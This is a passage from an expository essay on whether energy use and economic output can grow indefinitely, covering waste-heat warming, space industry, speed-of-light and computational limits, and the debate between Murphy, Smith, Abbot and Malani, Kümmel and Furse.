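| 400 | 180,000 | 350 watts | 80 °C |
| 417 | 266,000 | 520 watts | 100 °C |

The Earth's temperature barely changes for the first two centuries, but after four centuries the oceans are close to boiling. A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, which slows the warming, but not enough to offset energy use that grows tenfold every century.

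At the same growth rate, energy use would take about 400 years to equal all the sunlight that reaches Earth, about 1,300 years to equal the Sun's whole output, and another 1,100 years to equal the output of all 100 billion stars in the Milky Way. The 2011 post started from 12 terawatts instead of 18, which changes the dates by less than two decades. In that version, covering all land with solar panels that are 20 percent efficient would meet demand for 275 years. Murphy asked where people would then grow food.

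Murphy's calculation is a proof by absurdity that energy use on Earth can't keep growing at its historical rate for even 500 years. In the post, he called its assumptions "deeply flawed" and said that this was the point. In the Nature Physics article, he wrote that growth will stop for other reasons long before the planet gets hot, because population growth is slowing, fossil fuels can be used only once, and energy use already grows more slowly than it did fifty years ago.

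Waste heat has little effect today. Balbi and Lingam put it at 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added to the air.

The date depends mostly on the growth rate. Murphy's equation gives 417 years until boiling if energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, but about 960 years at 1 percent. Budyko's estimate of two hundred years implies growth of about 5 percent a year. Energy use no longer grows that fast, so his date has moved further into the future.

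The date could also come sooner if energy use grew faster. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, point out that the electricity use of artificial intelligence has lately grown by 15 percent a year. If all energy use grew at that rate, they calculate, Earth would reach the boiling point in 67 years. But by their own figures, AI used only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, or about 0.05 terawatts. Starting from that amount, growth of 15 percent a year would take a little over a century to bring Earth to the boiling point. They also list reasons to expect growth to slow, including the price of electricity and more efficient chips.

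### Which energy sources add heat

Coal, oil and gas store energy from sunlight that plants captured millions of years ago, so burning them releases heat that would otherwise have stayed underground. Nuclear reactors release energy stored in atoms. Solar power satellites would collect sunlight that was going to miss the planet and beam the energy down. All of these add to $q$.

Wind turbines and dams change where heat appears but not how much there is, because friction would have turned the energy of the wind and the river into heat anyway.

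Solar panels fall somewhere in between, because they are dark. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on pale sand that reflects 30 of them. If someone covers the sand with a perfectly black panel, the panel absorbs all 100, so Earth keeps 30 units that it would have lost. A panel that turned all the light into electricity would therefore add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity. One with a more realistic efficiency of 20 percent would add 1.5. (A fusion power station that turned 40 percent of its heat into electricity would add 2.5.)

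If energy use grows 2.3 percent a year, reducing the heat from each unit of energy to 0.3 units delays any given temperature by only 52 years. Solar power on Earth also has a supply limit. If perfect panels covered the whole planet and reflected nothing, people would have no more sunlight to collect, and Murphy's equation gives a warming of about 23 degrees.

If energy use keeps growing, heat would become a limit before fusion fuel ran out. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could supply energy at the present rate of use for about 25 billion years. If use grew by 2 percent a year, the deuterium would last only about 1,000 years, and the heat would boil the oceans after about 500. This supports Deutsch's view that people need not run out of energy, but it also shows that they can't use as much as they like, even with a plentiful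 supply.

### How much warming is too much

Warming would threaten life on Earth long before the oceans boiled. Balbi and Lingam, who study whether planets can support life, use two lower thresholds. According to ecological models they cite, a rapid warming of about 6 degrees might cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. At about 42 degrees, so much water vapour would reach the upper atmosphere that the planet could gradually lose its water to space.

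They count from 1800 and find that energy use growing by about 1 percent a year makes an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years. By Murphy's equation, growth of 2.3 percent a year from today's level would cause 6 degrees of warming in about 280 years and 42 degrees in about 375. Choosing a much stricter limit than boiling therefore brings the date forward by less than 150 years.

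These equations treat the planet as a single surface with one temperature. Balbi and Lingam compared theirs with a detailed climate simulation of the waste heat from industrial regions in 2100. For the United States and western Europe, the simple equation gave 0.36 degrees of warming and the simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54. That is close enough for estimates in centuries, because with exponential growth even a large error in the heat changes the dates only a little. The equations leave out changes in clouds and ice, which could make the warming worse.

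### From a limit on heat to a ceiling on output

None of these calculations includes economic output. In *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, Hein and Rudelle (2020) tried to connect output to energy use. Using world data from 1960 to 2015, they found that output rose roughly in proportion to energy use raised to the power of 1.48. At that rate, a tenfold increase in energy use corresponds to about a 30-fold increase in output, so each unit of energy supports more output as the economy grows.

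They then assumed that the economy would stop growing once Earth was 7 degrees warmer than before industrialisation. Greenhouse gases and waste heat both count towards this limit, so if greenhouse warming stops at 2 degrees, waste heat can add another 5.

Existing kinds of renewable energy have a lower ceiling, because wind farms and solar panels compete with other uses of land. Hein and Rudelle used estimates of this ceiling ranging from 200,000 to 1 million terawatt-hours a year, compared with total energy use of 162,000 in 2017. They assumed renewables add no heat, which slightly understates the effect of solar panels.

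| Energy supply | Greenhouse warming | Highest possible output (2017 = 1) | Year reached at 2 percent growth | Year reached at 1 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing renewables, low estimate | 5 degrees | 1.3 | 2030 | 2042 |
| Existing renewables, high estimate | 2 degrees | 14 | 2151 | 2284 |
| Unlimited fusion or space solar | 5 degrees | 1,784 | 2395 | 2769 |
| Unlimited fusion or space solar | 2 degrees | 7,003 | 2464 | 2907 |

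The ceilings differ by a factor of more than 5,000, mainly because of the energy supply. Fusion or solar satellites would multiply the possible size of the economy by 500 or more. People would have to learn how to build them, so in this model new knowledge raises the ceiling but doesn't remove it.

Greenhouse warming reduces the amount of heat that energy use can safely add. If the planet could stand only 5 degrees of warming and greenhouse gases had already caused all of it, fusion power would be useless for growth, because its heat would push warming past the limit.

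The model's weak point is the link between energy and output. It extends a pattern from 55 years of data over four centuries, and it assumes that output cannot grow unless energy use does. Hein and Rudelle say that their ceilings would not hold if economies could break that link. The table therefore shows what would follow if the historical pattern continued, but it is not evidence that the pattern must continue.

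### Growth that slows down without stopping

In *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (2025), the American economists Chadwick Curtis and Steven Lugauer model warming that gradually reduces growth instead of stopping it at a fixed temperature. Without heat damage, technology in their model would raise output per person by 1.9 percent a year. But production releases heat, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces both current output and the growth of technology.

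People can offset this by reducing the heat released per unit of output. The economists take 0.4 percent a year as the normal rate of reduction, based on world figures since 1970. This rate covers everything that might help, from better machines to factories in space. The table shows how much heat lowers output per person, compared with an economy that has no heat damage.

| Year | Loss if heat per unit of output stays the same | Loss if it falls by 0.4 percent a year | Loss if it falls by 1 percent a year | Output per person in the 0.4 percent case (2022 = 1) |
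|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 1.5% | 0.7% | 0.02% | 4.3 |
| 2200 | 39.3% | 19.0% | 3.1% | 23 |
| 2300 | 85.6% | 66.6% | 18.8% | 63 |
| 2400 | 97.5% | 90.9% | 49.7% | 112 |
| 2500 | 99.6% | 97.8% | 75.4% | 176 |
| 2600 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 89.2% | 265 |

The 99.5 percent loss is relative to an economy that would have grown about 53,000-fold. The last column, calculated from the losses and the 1.9 percent growth rate, shows that people in 2600 would still be 265 times richer than in 2022. Between 2500 and 2600 their incomes rise by about 0.4 percent a year, the rate at which heat per unit of output falls.

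The two rates match because if output grew faster than heat per unit of output fell, total heat and the damage from it would keep rising until the damage cancelled the extra growth. If heat per unit of output didn't fall, growth would stop with output per person at about 32 times its present level. If heat per unit of output fell by more than 1.9 percent a year, heat would never do any damage.

The dates are much less reliable than this result. In the simulations, waste heat alone warms Earth by 1 to 2 degrees by 2100. Murphy's equation, on which Curtis and Lugauer say they base theirs, gives about 0.02 degrees for the same growth in heat. Their equation omits the 33 degrees of warming from greenhouse gases, and they scale the waste-heat term so that the model matches today's temperature, which may explain the extra warming. Heat that grows by 1.5 percent a year would take about 260 years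 to make up even a fiftyfold difference, so the losses in the table may come more than two centuries too early.

Curtis and Lugauer warn that people in the model never change their behaviour. In reality, if heat were about to stop growth, anyone who found a way to reduce it could make a fortune, so more people would try. They also calculated that the losses should matter very little to people now at the discount rates economists normally use, which give less weight to the distant future. At a low rate, the losses are worth 30 percent of consumption or more.

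### Moving industry off the planet

Heat has to leave Earth only if people release it there. Tupy and Deutsch expect people to mine asteroids, and factories in orbit could radiate their heat into space.

Hein and Rudelle explain which activities would help. Beaming energy down from space doesn't, because people would still use it on the ground. What helps is doing the work in space and sending down only the result, as a communications satellite does. Computing suits this well, because information weighs nothing and takes little energy to transmit. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, the rocket company SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. (Smith works for Blue Origin, one of its competitors.)

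Food, housing and transport for people on Earth are harder to move off the planet. If Earth's economy stopped growing and total output still rose by 1 percent a year, the space economy would overtake Earth's in 70 years. After a few centuries nearly everything would be made in space, so either most people would live there too, or people on Earth would spend nearly all their income on things made there. Murphy's separate argument about food and energy prices is a reason to doubt the second possibility.

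Building such an economy would also be expensive. Hein and Rudelle cite a plan that needed an investment equal to 30 percent of the world's output in 2000. They argue that an economy already held back by heat might be too small to afford it, so people would have to start well before they reached the limit.

Another option is to block some sunlight with mirrors in space. Hein and Rudelle calculate that blocking 2 percent of it would triple the ceiling of 1,784 in their table. The mirrors would weigh about 10 million tons and add less than a century of growth.

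Energy use could grow for far longer if people left Earth. The Sun gives off about 1.4 billion times as much power as it would take to boil the oceans. To capture all of it, people would have to surround the Sun with solar collectors, called a Dyson sphere after the physicist Freeman Dyson. According to the 2011 post on Do the Math, all the material in Earth would make a shell only 4 millimetres thick at Earth's distance from the Sun. No known law of physics forbids building the sphere, so in Deutsch's terms people lack only the knowledge. If energy use grew at 2.3 percent a year, the sphere would supply enough for about 900 years after Earth had reached its limit.

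### The speed of light

After that, people would need other stars, and the speed of light limits how fast they could reach them. Suppose a civilisation sets out in every direction at the speed of light, $c$. After $t$ years it has reached everything within a distance of $ct$, which is a sphere of volume

$$V = \tfrac{4}{3}\pi (ct)^3$$

The volume grows as the cube of time. To find its growth rate, divide the amount added each year by the amount already there:

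$$\frac{1}{V}\frac{dV}{dt} = \frac{3}{t}$$

| Years since setting out | Growth rate of the volume | Years until it next doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 percent | 8 |
| 150 | 2 percent | 39 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 percent | 260 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 percent | 2,600 |

After 150 years the volume is growing by only 2 percent a year, and from then on by less. The civilisation gains more territory each year than the year before, but each gain is a smaller share of what it already has. In the Milky Way the rate would fall even faster, because the galaxy is a disc about 1,000 light years thick. Once the settlers had reached the top and bottom, they could spread only sideways.

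Energy use could grow faster than 3/$t$ for a while if people used a larger share of what they had already reached. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when this would end for a civilisation that expands only as it needs more energy. By their formula, if energy use grows by 2 percent a year from today's level, the frontier would have to move at the speed of light in a little under 2,100 years, when it is 150 light years away. Even if ships left today at the speed of light and people saved every star they reached for later use, demand would overtake supply in about 2,500 years.

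The speed of light is a better basis for a limit than the heat of Earth, because nobody can avoid it by moving. Better engines could bring a civilisation closer to the limit of 3/$t$, but not past it. So if known physics is right, energy use can't grow at a steady percentage rate forever, whatever people learn, though it could in principle keep growing for a very long time at an ever lower percentage rate. The limit doesn't restrict how much people value what they do with the energy.

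### How much thinking a joule can buy

Deutsch's main concern is knowledge, and creating it takes some energy, though much less than an industrial economy uses. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, calculated the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information.

To erase a bit, a computer must put a memory cell that could hold either 0 or 1 into a known state. This halves the number of possible states, so the cell's entropy falls by $k \ln 2$. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much, and at temperature $T$ they gain it by receiving heat of at least

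$$E = kT \ln 2$$

Erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Today's computers use far more, so engineers could still make them much more efficient. At the minimum, the 18 terawatts the world uses would be enough to erase about 6 × 10³³ bits every second.

The formula also shows that erasing a bit takes less energy at lower temperatures. In 1979 Dyson used a similar idea to argue that life could think forever on a finite supply of energy. The universe cools as it expands, and living things that cooled with it would think more slowly but use less energy for each thought.

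Suppose a civilisation halves its temperature after every trillion thoughts. If the first trillion use one unit of energy, the next trillion use half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. The total never exceeds two units, although the number of thoughts has no limit. Each stage takes longer than the one before, but this doesn't matter in a universe that lasts forever. Cold objects also lose heat slowly, so Dyson proposed that the thinkers hibernate for longer and longer periods to cool down.

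Dyson's scheme is a good example of what Deutsch means by unlimited knowledge without unlimited resources. If it worked, the supply of energy would not limit the total amount of thought, but it would limit how fast anyone could think.

### The objection from an accelerating universe

In 1998 astronomers discovered that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. They call the unknown cause dark energy. In 2000 the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman argued in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that this acceleration makes eternal life impossible.

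The accelerating expansion of the universe causes two problems for Dyson's argument. Distant galaxies move away too fast for anything sent from here to reach them, which puts most of the universe's matter and energy permanently out of reach. The boundary of the reachable region also gives off a very faint heat, at about 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin if dark energy stays constant. Nothing can cool itself below that temperature by radiating, so the energy needed to erase a bit stops falling. Even turning the Sun's whole mass into energy would allow people to erase only about 10¹⁰⁰ bits.

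*The Beginning and the End*, a 2013 work on the long-term future of life, reports that Dyson replied by replacing digital computers with analog ones, which work with continuous quantities, and that this rescued the core of the scheme but fails if the acceleration continues. Landauer's minimum also applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer, which can run every step backwards, never has to erase anything, so in theory it could avoid this minimum energy use. Krauss and Starkman accepted that this was possible in theory but criticised the idea. Real machines make errors, and correcting an error normally means erasing something.

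In a later paper, *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman concluded that the accelerating expansion of the universe puts a finite limit on the total information any civilisation can ever store and process. *Limits on Efficient Computation in the Physical World* puts the most information any one experiment could access at about 10¹²² bits. *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that the universe can have performed no more than 10¹²⁰ operations in its history.

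Exponential growth can reach even these numbers within thousands of years. If the world now stores roughly 10²³ bits and that amount doubled every two years, it would reach 10¹²² bits in about 660 years. At 2.3 percent growth a year, it would take 9,900 years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* notes that practical limits on computing are probably much lower, because such calculations assume feats like expansion at the speed of light.

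A limit on storage is less serious for Deutsch than a limit on processing. People whose storage is full can still replace a bad theory with a better one, as the colonists between the galaxies could. But every replacement takes some computation, so if total computation is finite, the improvements must eventually end. If Krauss and Starkman's conclusion is right, it therefore contradicts the claim that knowledge can grow without end, as well as the claim that energy use can.

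### What dark energy turns out to be

Deutsch had once argued for a different way to get unlimited computation, the omega-point theory. According to this theory, the universe would eventually collapse, releasing so much energy that people could perform infinitely many computations in a finite time. *The Beginning and the End* quotes his summary, in which "the effective energy supply" is unlimited although the universe is finite. The theory fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, because the universe would then never collapse.

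In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch replied that nobody yet knows what dark energy is, and that people may one day learn to use it as an energy source for creating knowledge. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that physics has settled the matter, because Krauss and Starkman's result depends on how dark energy behaves in the distant future. But his reply gives no reason to expect a favourable answer. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) surveys many rival models of dark energy and calls most of them "dead ends for life".

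In March 2025, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies from a telescope in Arizona, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening. The evidence fell short of the standard physicists require for a discovery. If dark energy eventually faded, the expansion of the universe would stop accelerating, the minimum temperature would disappear, and something like Dyson's scheme might be possible again. But the measurements cover only the past, and models that fit them equally well can imply very different futures, including one in which the universe collapses.

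## 2011 to 2025: whether output can grow when energy use does not

Heat limits how much energy people can use on Earth, but it doesn't directly limit how much economic output they can get from that energy. Murphy needs a second argument, about prices, to show that output is limited too. He made it on Do the Math in 2011 and again in *Nature Physics* in 2022. If he is right, output will probably stop growing within a century of energy use levelling off.

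### Can necessities become almost free?

Murphy imagines an economy in which half of output depends on physical resources such as food, energy and materials. The other half comes from activities that need very little of them, such as counselling, gambling and trading fine art. He then supposes that the supply of physical goods stops growing while total output still grows by 2.3 percent a year.

| Years after physical growth stops | Total output | Physical goods | Physical share |
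|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

After 200 years people would spend half a percent of their income on everything physical. Murphy finds it "ludicrous" that essential goods would become almost free when their supply could no longer grow, since one person could then buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that physical goods must keep some minimum share of output, and that once they reach it, the rest of the economy must stop growing too.

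The date depends on that minimum. If physical goods are worth 50 and must make up at least a fraction $s$ of output, output can't exceed $50/s$. In Murphy's illustration $s$ is a quarter, so the maximum is 200, which the economy reaches after 30 years. If $s$ is 1 percent, the maximum is 5,000 and growth lasts 170 years. Murphy says the quarter is arbitrary, and his argument gives no way to work out the real figure.

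Better machines could do more with a fixed supply of energy, but Murphy expects little from them. His best example is lighting. The light from each watt rose roughly tenfold per century as people moved from candles to gas lamps to electric bulbs. But even a perfect source of white light would give only about 251 lumens per watt (a lumen is a unit of visible light), and in 2022 Murphy estimated that LEDs were within a factor of three of that maximum. At the historical rate, they would reach it in less than 50 years.

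Electric motors are already 80 to 90 percent efficient. In the 2011 Do the Math post, Murphy estimated that about two thirds of American energy went through heat engines, mostly in power stations and vehicles, and that engineers couldn't improve these much more than twofold. Replacing every furnace and water heater with a perfect heat pump would save only 9 percent of the country's energy. Overall, he estimated that efficiency could double, which would take 70 years at 1 percent a year. He allowed that some readers might prefer to assume it could quadruple, which would take another 70 years.

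### Air, food and farmers

The economist Noah Smith, who trained as a physicist, replied to Murphy on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, that air is essential and finite but costs nothing. If someone tried to buy all of it, the price would rise until the buyer had to stop, which is why attempts to corner a market nearly always fail.

Air is free because a price reflects what people would pay for a little more of something, and nobody would pay for an extra breath. They would still give everything they own to keep breathing. Murphy confuses what people would pay for a little more with what they would pay to avoid losing all of it. But Smith's example is an easy one, since everyone already has as much air as they want. Murphy is asking about a resource at its limit, when people may want more than they can get.

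Food is a harder test, because producing it takes land, labour and energy. The nineteenth-century statistician Ernst Engel observed that richer families spend a smaller share of their income on food, and whole countries have also done so as they became richer. *Entropy and the Limits to Growth* (Kümmel, 2024) reports that agriculture made up less than 3 percent of American output in 1992 and 0.6 percent in 2009. Households spend a larger share than this on food, but much of that pays for processing, transport and cooking. Growing food is about as necessary as anything people do, yet its share of American output is already close to the half percent that Murphy considers absurd.

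Murphy anticipated this case in his 2011 post, arguing that if food shrank to 1 percent of the economy, farmers would earn far less than everyone else. That follows only if the number of farmers stays the same. Suppose a village has 100 workers, of whom 50 farm, and each earns 1,000 dollars. Then suppose total income rises tenfold while the harvest is still worth 50,000 dollars. If 50 people still farm, they earn 1,000 dollars each and their neighbours earn 19,000. But if 5 people can bring in the harvest, they earn 10,000 dollars each, and so does everyone else.

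Something like this happened in every rich country, but while energy use was growing. Tractors and fertiliser replaced farm workers, and Murphy notes that Americans now use about 10 kilocalories of energy to put one kilocalorie of food on the table. Appetite also limits how much people eat, whereas people have so far wanted more heating, cooling and travel as they got richer. So the history of food shows that a necessity can become a tiny share of spending, but not that energy would do the same if its supply were fixed.

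### What Murphy conceded

Smith was responding to *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy's account on Do the Math of his dinner with an economics professor. The professor suggested that people could live in virtual mansions, which would take little energy to run. Murphy replied that a supercomputer at his university used 50,000 times as much power as a human body, and that many people would prefer real flowers and real rain. Smith thought this preference was irrelevant, because the economy would still be growing if a hundred people refused to enter the virtual world and everyone else kept getting richer inside it.

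Over dessert, the professor argued that chefs could make the same ingredients worth more by arranging them better, and could keep inventing better desserts for 400 years. Murphy answered that the food all goes to the same place. Afterwards he conceded that continuing to accumulate knowledge and improve life without using more energy would be a form of economic growth, though he preferred to call it "development". He thought it might continue for thousands of years but doubted that it could make life ten times better every century.

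Smith took this as conceding the whole argument. It is a large concession, because real output is supposed to include improvements in quality. If a restaurant serves a better dessert at the same price, statisticians should in principle record a fall in the price of dessert and a rise in real output. In practice they catch only some of these improvements. Murphy's remaining claim is about speed, and we can't work out how fast quality might improve from either the limits on motors and lamps or the price of food.

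Smith doesn't expect endless growth either. He thinks people will eventually have everything they want, perhaps because they learn to change their own desires. In that case growth would end without any shortage of energy or ideas.

### Growth with flat power use

Abbot and Malani begin their own analysis with an equation that is true by definition:

$$P = \frac{N y}{a}$$

Here $P$ is the power people use, $N$ is the population, $y$ is income per person and $a$ is output per unit of energy. In growth rates, this becomes

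$$g_P = g_N + g_y - g_a$$

From 1965 to 2020, the world's population grew by 1.54 percent a year, income per person by 1.73 percent and output per unit of energy by 1.20 percent. Energy use therefore grew by 1.54 + 1.73 − 1.20 = 2.07 percent a year.

If power use stopped growing and output per unit of energy kept rising at its historical rate, total output could grow by 1.2 percent a year. With a constant population, income per person would also grow by 1.2 percent a year, about 69 percent of its historical rate of 1.73 percent. People would be 3.3 times richer in a century and nearly 120 times richer in four centuries. If the population shrank by 0.53 percent a year, income per person could keep growing at 1.73 percent.

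We can't tell from the equation whether the 1.2 percent can continue. If all of it came from better machines, and Murphy is right that machines can only double their efficiency, it would stop after 58 years. But the figure also covers changes in what people buy. An economy that shifts from steel to software gets more output from each joule even if neither industry becomes more efficient.

The figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Abbot and Malani put the growth of output per unit of energy at 1.89 percent a year over almost the same period, apparently because they use different figures for world output. Murphy's data give 1.1 percent. If energy use stayed constant for a century, output would triple at 1.1 percent a year but grow to 6.5 times its starting level at 1.89 percent.

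### A model in which people produce ideas

Abbot and Malani then ask what would happen if new ideas became harder to find. They use a Cobb-Douglas function, as Solow and Stiglitz did, with power as an input. They estimate from data on 66 countries that a 1 percent increase in power raises output by only 0.02 percent, compared with 0.54 percent for other capital and 0.44 percent for labour. Total factor productivity grew by 1 percent a year.

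For future productivity they use an equation like Jones's:

$$g_A = \alpha L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of workers, who produce the ideas. A higher $\beta$ means that the difficulty of finding ideas increases faster as productivity, $A$, rises. Abbot and Malani set $\lambda$ to 1, as Bloom and colleagues did when they estimated $\beta$ to be between 0.9 and 7.2 for different industries.

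| How productivity develops | When waste heat stops growth |
|---|---|
| Grows by 1 percent a year, as in the past | About 300 years |
| $\beta$ = 0.9 | Never |
| $\beta$ = 1 | More than 1,000 years |
| $\beta$ = 1.1 | Less than 200 years |
| $\beta$ = 2.5 (median estimate from Bloom and colleagues) | Less than 100 years |

A small change in $\beta$ moves the date from less than two centuries away to never. Abbot and Malani therefore distrust confident forecasts in either direction.

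The sensitivity is extreme because they assume output keeps growing at its historical rate whatever happens to productivity. Power has to make up any shortfall, and 1 percent more power adds only 0.02 percent to output, so if productivity growth fell by 0.1 percentage points, power use would have to grow about 5 percentage points faster. No real economy would burn that much fuel to keep its growth rate up. With $\beta$ at 2.5, we should expect growth to slow down long before heat became a problem. The last row of the table is therefore evidence that growth depends on ideas, but it is little help in predicting when the planet will overheat.

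The same small number also means that if power use stayed flat instead of growing by 2.07 percent a year, output growth in this model would fall by only 0.04 percentage points. With flat power use, the equation for $P$ allowed output to grow by 1.2 percent a year. The Cobb-Douglas function allows more than 3 percent because it lets firms replace energy with other inputs indefinitely.

### When a fixed input caps output

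A more general function lets us vary how easily firms can do this. Suppose output depends on energy, $E$, and on everything else, $K$:

$$Y = \left[\theta (a_E E)^{\rho} + (1-\theta)(a_K K)^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, stays constant however much of each input the economy uses. The terms $a_E$ and $a_K$ measure how well people use each input, and $\theta$ is the weight on energy. Setting $\sigma$ to 1 gives the Cobb-Douglas function.

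If $\sigma$ is below 1, then $\rho$ is negative, and $(a_K K)^{\rho}$ gets smaller as $K$ grows. With unlimited machines and labour, it disappears, leaving

$$Y_{\max} = \theta^{1/\rho}\, a_E E$$

So with a fixed supply of energy, output has a ceiling unless $a_E$ keeps rising. In the table, energy's share of income starts at 5 percent, its supply never changes, and people don't learn to use it better.

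| Other inputs | Output if $\sigma$ = 0.5 | Energy's share of income | Output if $\sigma$ = 1 | Energy's share of income | Output if $\sigma$ = 2 | Energy's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 8.9 | 5% | 9.3 | 1.6% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 79 | 5% | 91 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 708 | 5% | 906 | 0.2% |

When $\sigma$ is 0.5, output can never exceed 20, and as it approaches 20, nearly all income goes to the owners of energy. This is almost the opposite of Murphy's picture, in which growth stops because energy's share of spending has become too small. In this function, the sign of an approaching limit would be a share that kept rising, so energy is not what is holding the economy back while its share is falling.

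Murphy's belief that a scarce necessity can't become cheap is nevertheless correct when $\sigma$ is below 1 and $a_E$ has stopped rising. If people keep learning to use energy better, $a_E$ rises and so does the ceiling on output. Doubling $a_E$ raises the ceiling from 20 to 40, and in the long run output can grow as fast as $a_E$ does.

### What can replace what

Abbot and Malani look for evidence of substitution in the world's use of 18 resources since about 1960. The table shows six of them.

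| Resource | Growth in use per year | Growth in output per unit used |
|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.07% | 3.85% |
| Tin | 0.82% | 3.32% |
| Power | 2.07% | 1.89% |
| Copper | 2.88% | 1.29% |
| Aluminium | 4.58% | −0.40% |
| Lithium | 5.52% | −1.28% |

The world economy grew several times larger on almost the same area of land. Land use per unit of power fell by about two thirds, while aluminium use per unit of power nearly quadrupled. Abbot and Malani also cite evidence that resource prices have stayed roughly constant for decades. They conclude that production methods are flexible enough for growth to continue after particular resources run out, though they warn that the change could bring shocks.

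These figures are good evidence against treating any one metal as a limit on growth, but they are less useful for energy. People used less tin and lead relative to other inputs and more aluminium, which takes a lot of electricity to make, and the world's use of power roughly tripled. Abbot and Malani also had to assume that $\sigma$ equals 1 to turn the quantities into a measure of each resource's importance, so we can't use their result to estimate $\sigma$.

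### How much a joule can be worth

The dispute therefore comes down to whether output per unit of energy has a ceiling. We can write it as a product:

$$\frac{\text{output}}{\text{energy}} = \frac{\text{useful work}}{\text{energy}} \times \frac{\text{output}}{\text{useful work}}$$

Useful work here means the motion, heat and light that people want from energy. Physics limits how much of it they can get from each joule, and Murphy's examples show that many machines are not far from their limits. Heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules, though a heat pump can draw some of them from the outside air.

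No law of physics limits the value of useful work. Abbot and Malani accuse Murphy of a "category error" for applying physical limits to output, which is not a physical quantity. Their example is a pill that prevents pain or dementia in old age. People would pay a great deal for it, and making one more pill would take very little energy.

Murphy could reply that a few such examples don't represent the whole economy. People also want hot showers and journeys, and he argues that growth can't continue as long as such activities remain a finite portion of spending. That is true if the portion stays fixed, but if it can keep shrinking, as farming's has, these activities don't limit total output. Still, the lack of a known limit is a weak reason to expect output per joule to rise tenfold every century. That would take a steady supply of new and better goods, each improving people's lives by as large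 a percentage as the last.

### Does energy matter more than it costs?

Some physicists think economists underrate energy because it is cheap. In industrial countries, about 70 percent of the cost of production goes to labour, 25 percent to capital and 5 percent to energy. Economists normally assume that these shares measure how much each input contributes to output, because a firm that could gain by using more energy and less labour would already have done so.

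Kümmel, a physicist at the University of Würzburg, replies that firms often can't make the exchange. A factory whose machines are running at full capacity gains nothing from more electricity, and it can't replace its remaining workers until someone invents machines that do their jobs. If so, the low price of energy is a poor guide to how much it contributes. Kümmel and others have estimated the contributions from data on past growth, and they find that energy's is much larger than 5 percent and labour's is much smaller than 70 percent. By these estimates, most of the growth that economists attribute to technical progress comes from energy, and Kümmel credits human creativity with the rest.

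Furse (2025), in *Are there biophysical limits to technical change?*, sympathises with the conclusion but rejects the method. Energy, capital and output rose together for most of the last century, so many different equations fit the data well. Critics have also shown that functions of this kind can fit almost any national accounts, because output equals the sum of incomes by definition. Abbot and Malani estimated energy's contribution at 2 percent, using a regression that did not force it to match energy's cost. This is evidence against Kümmel, although their method has some of the same weaknesses.

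The economist Edward Denison used the cost share in 1979 to argue that losing 1 percent of its energy would reduce an economy's output by about 0.05 percent. Furse considers this absurd because it implies that losing half of all energy would reduce output by only 2.5 percent. But an estimate for a small loss may not apply to a large one. The next table uses the function above, again with energy at 5 percent of income, and holds all other inputs fixed.

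| Energy lost | Output lost if $\sigma$ = 1 | Output lost if $\sigma$ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 11% | 31% |
| 99% | 21% | 83% |

The cost share gives the right answer in both cases when the loss is small, but it is badly misleading when the loss is very large and energy is hard to replace. So economists can be right that a little more energy would add little to output today, even if Kümmel is also right that an economy without energy would collapse. He makes the same point about food. Agriculture's tiny share of output understates the harm a country would suffer if it lost its harvest, because the price of food would soar in a famine.

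### Useful work and income

Furse prefers exergy economics, which follows energy through to its final use. In one example, a coal-fired power station supplies a light bulb, and 7.4 percent of the coal's exergy ends up as light. Adding up such chains gives a country's total useful work. Output per worker then equals the exergy each worker uses, multiplied by the efficiency of turning it into useful work and by the output from each unit of useful work.

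Worldwide, the exergy delivered to users per worker has hardly changed since the 1970s. The efficiency of converting it into useful work can't exceed 100 percent, and the practical limits are much lower. If both stop growing, output per worker can rise only if people get more output from each unit of useful work. Furse doubts that this will happen fast enough to keep growth at its old rate. Across 101 countries, useful work per worker accounts for more than 90 percent of the variation in output per worker (both on logarithmic scales), and no country has a high income with little useful work. In the United States, the ratio between useful work and output changed little over a century.

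This is the best evidence that growth has depended on energy in practice, but it doesn't show which causes which. People who become richer for any reason buy larger homes and travel more, and so use more energy. The amount of useful work per dollar of American output has also been falling since the 1970s, though Furse suspects that some of this fall is an illusion. The six economies with the most output per unit of useful work are Hong Kong, Ireland, Singapore, Panama, Mauritius and Switzerland, all of which he classes as tax havens. Companies can record profits there that they earned with energy used elsewhere.

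### Garrett's fixed ratio

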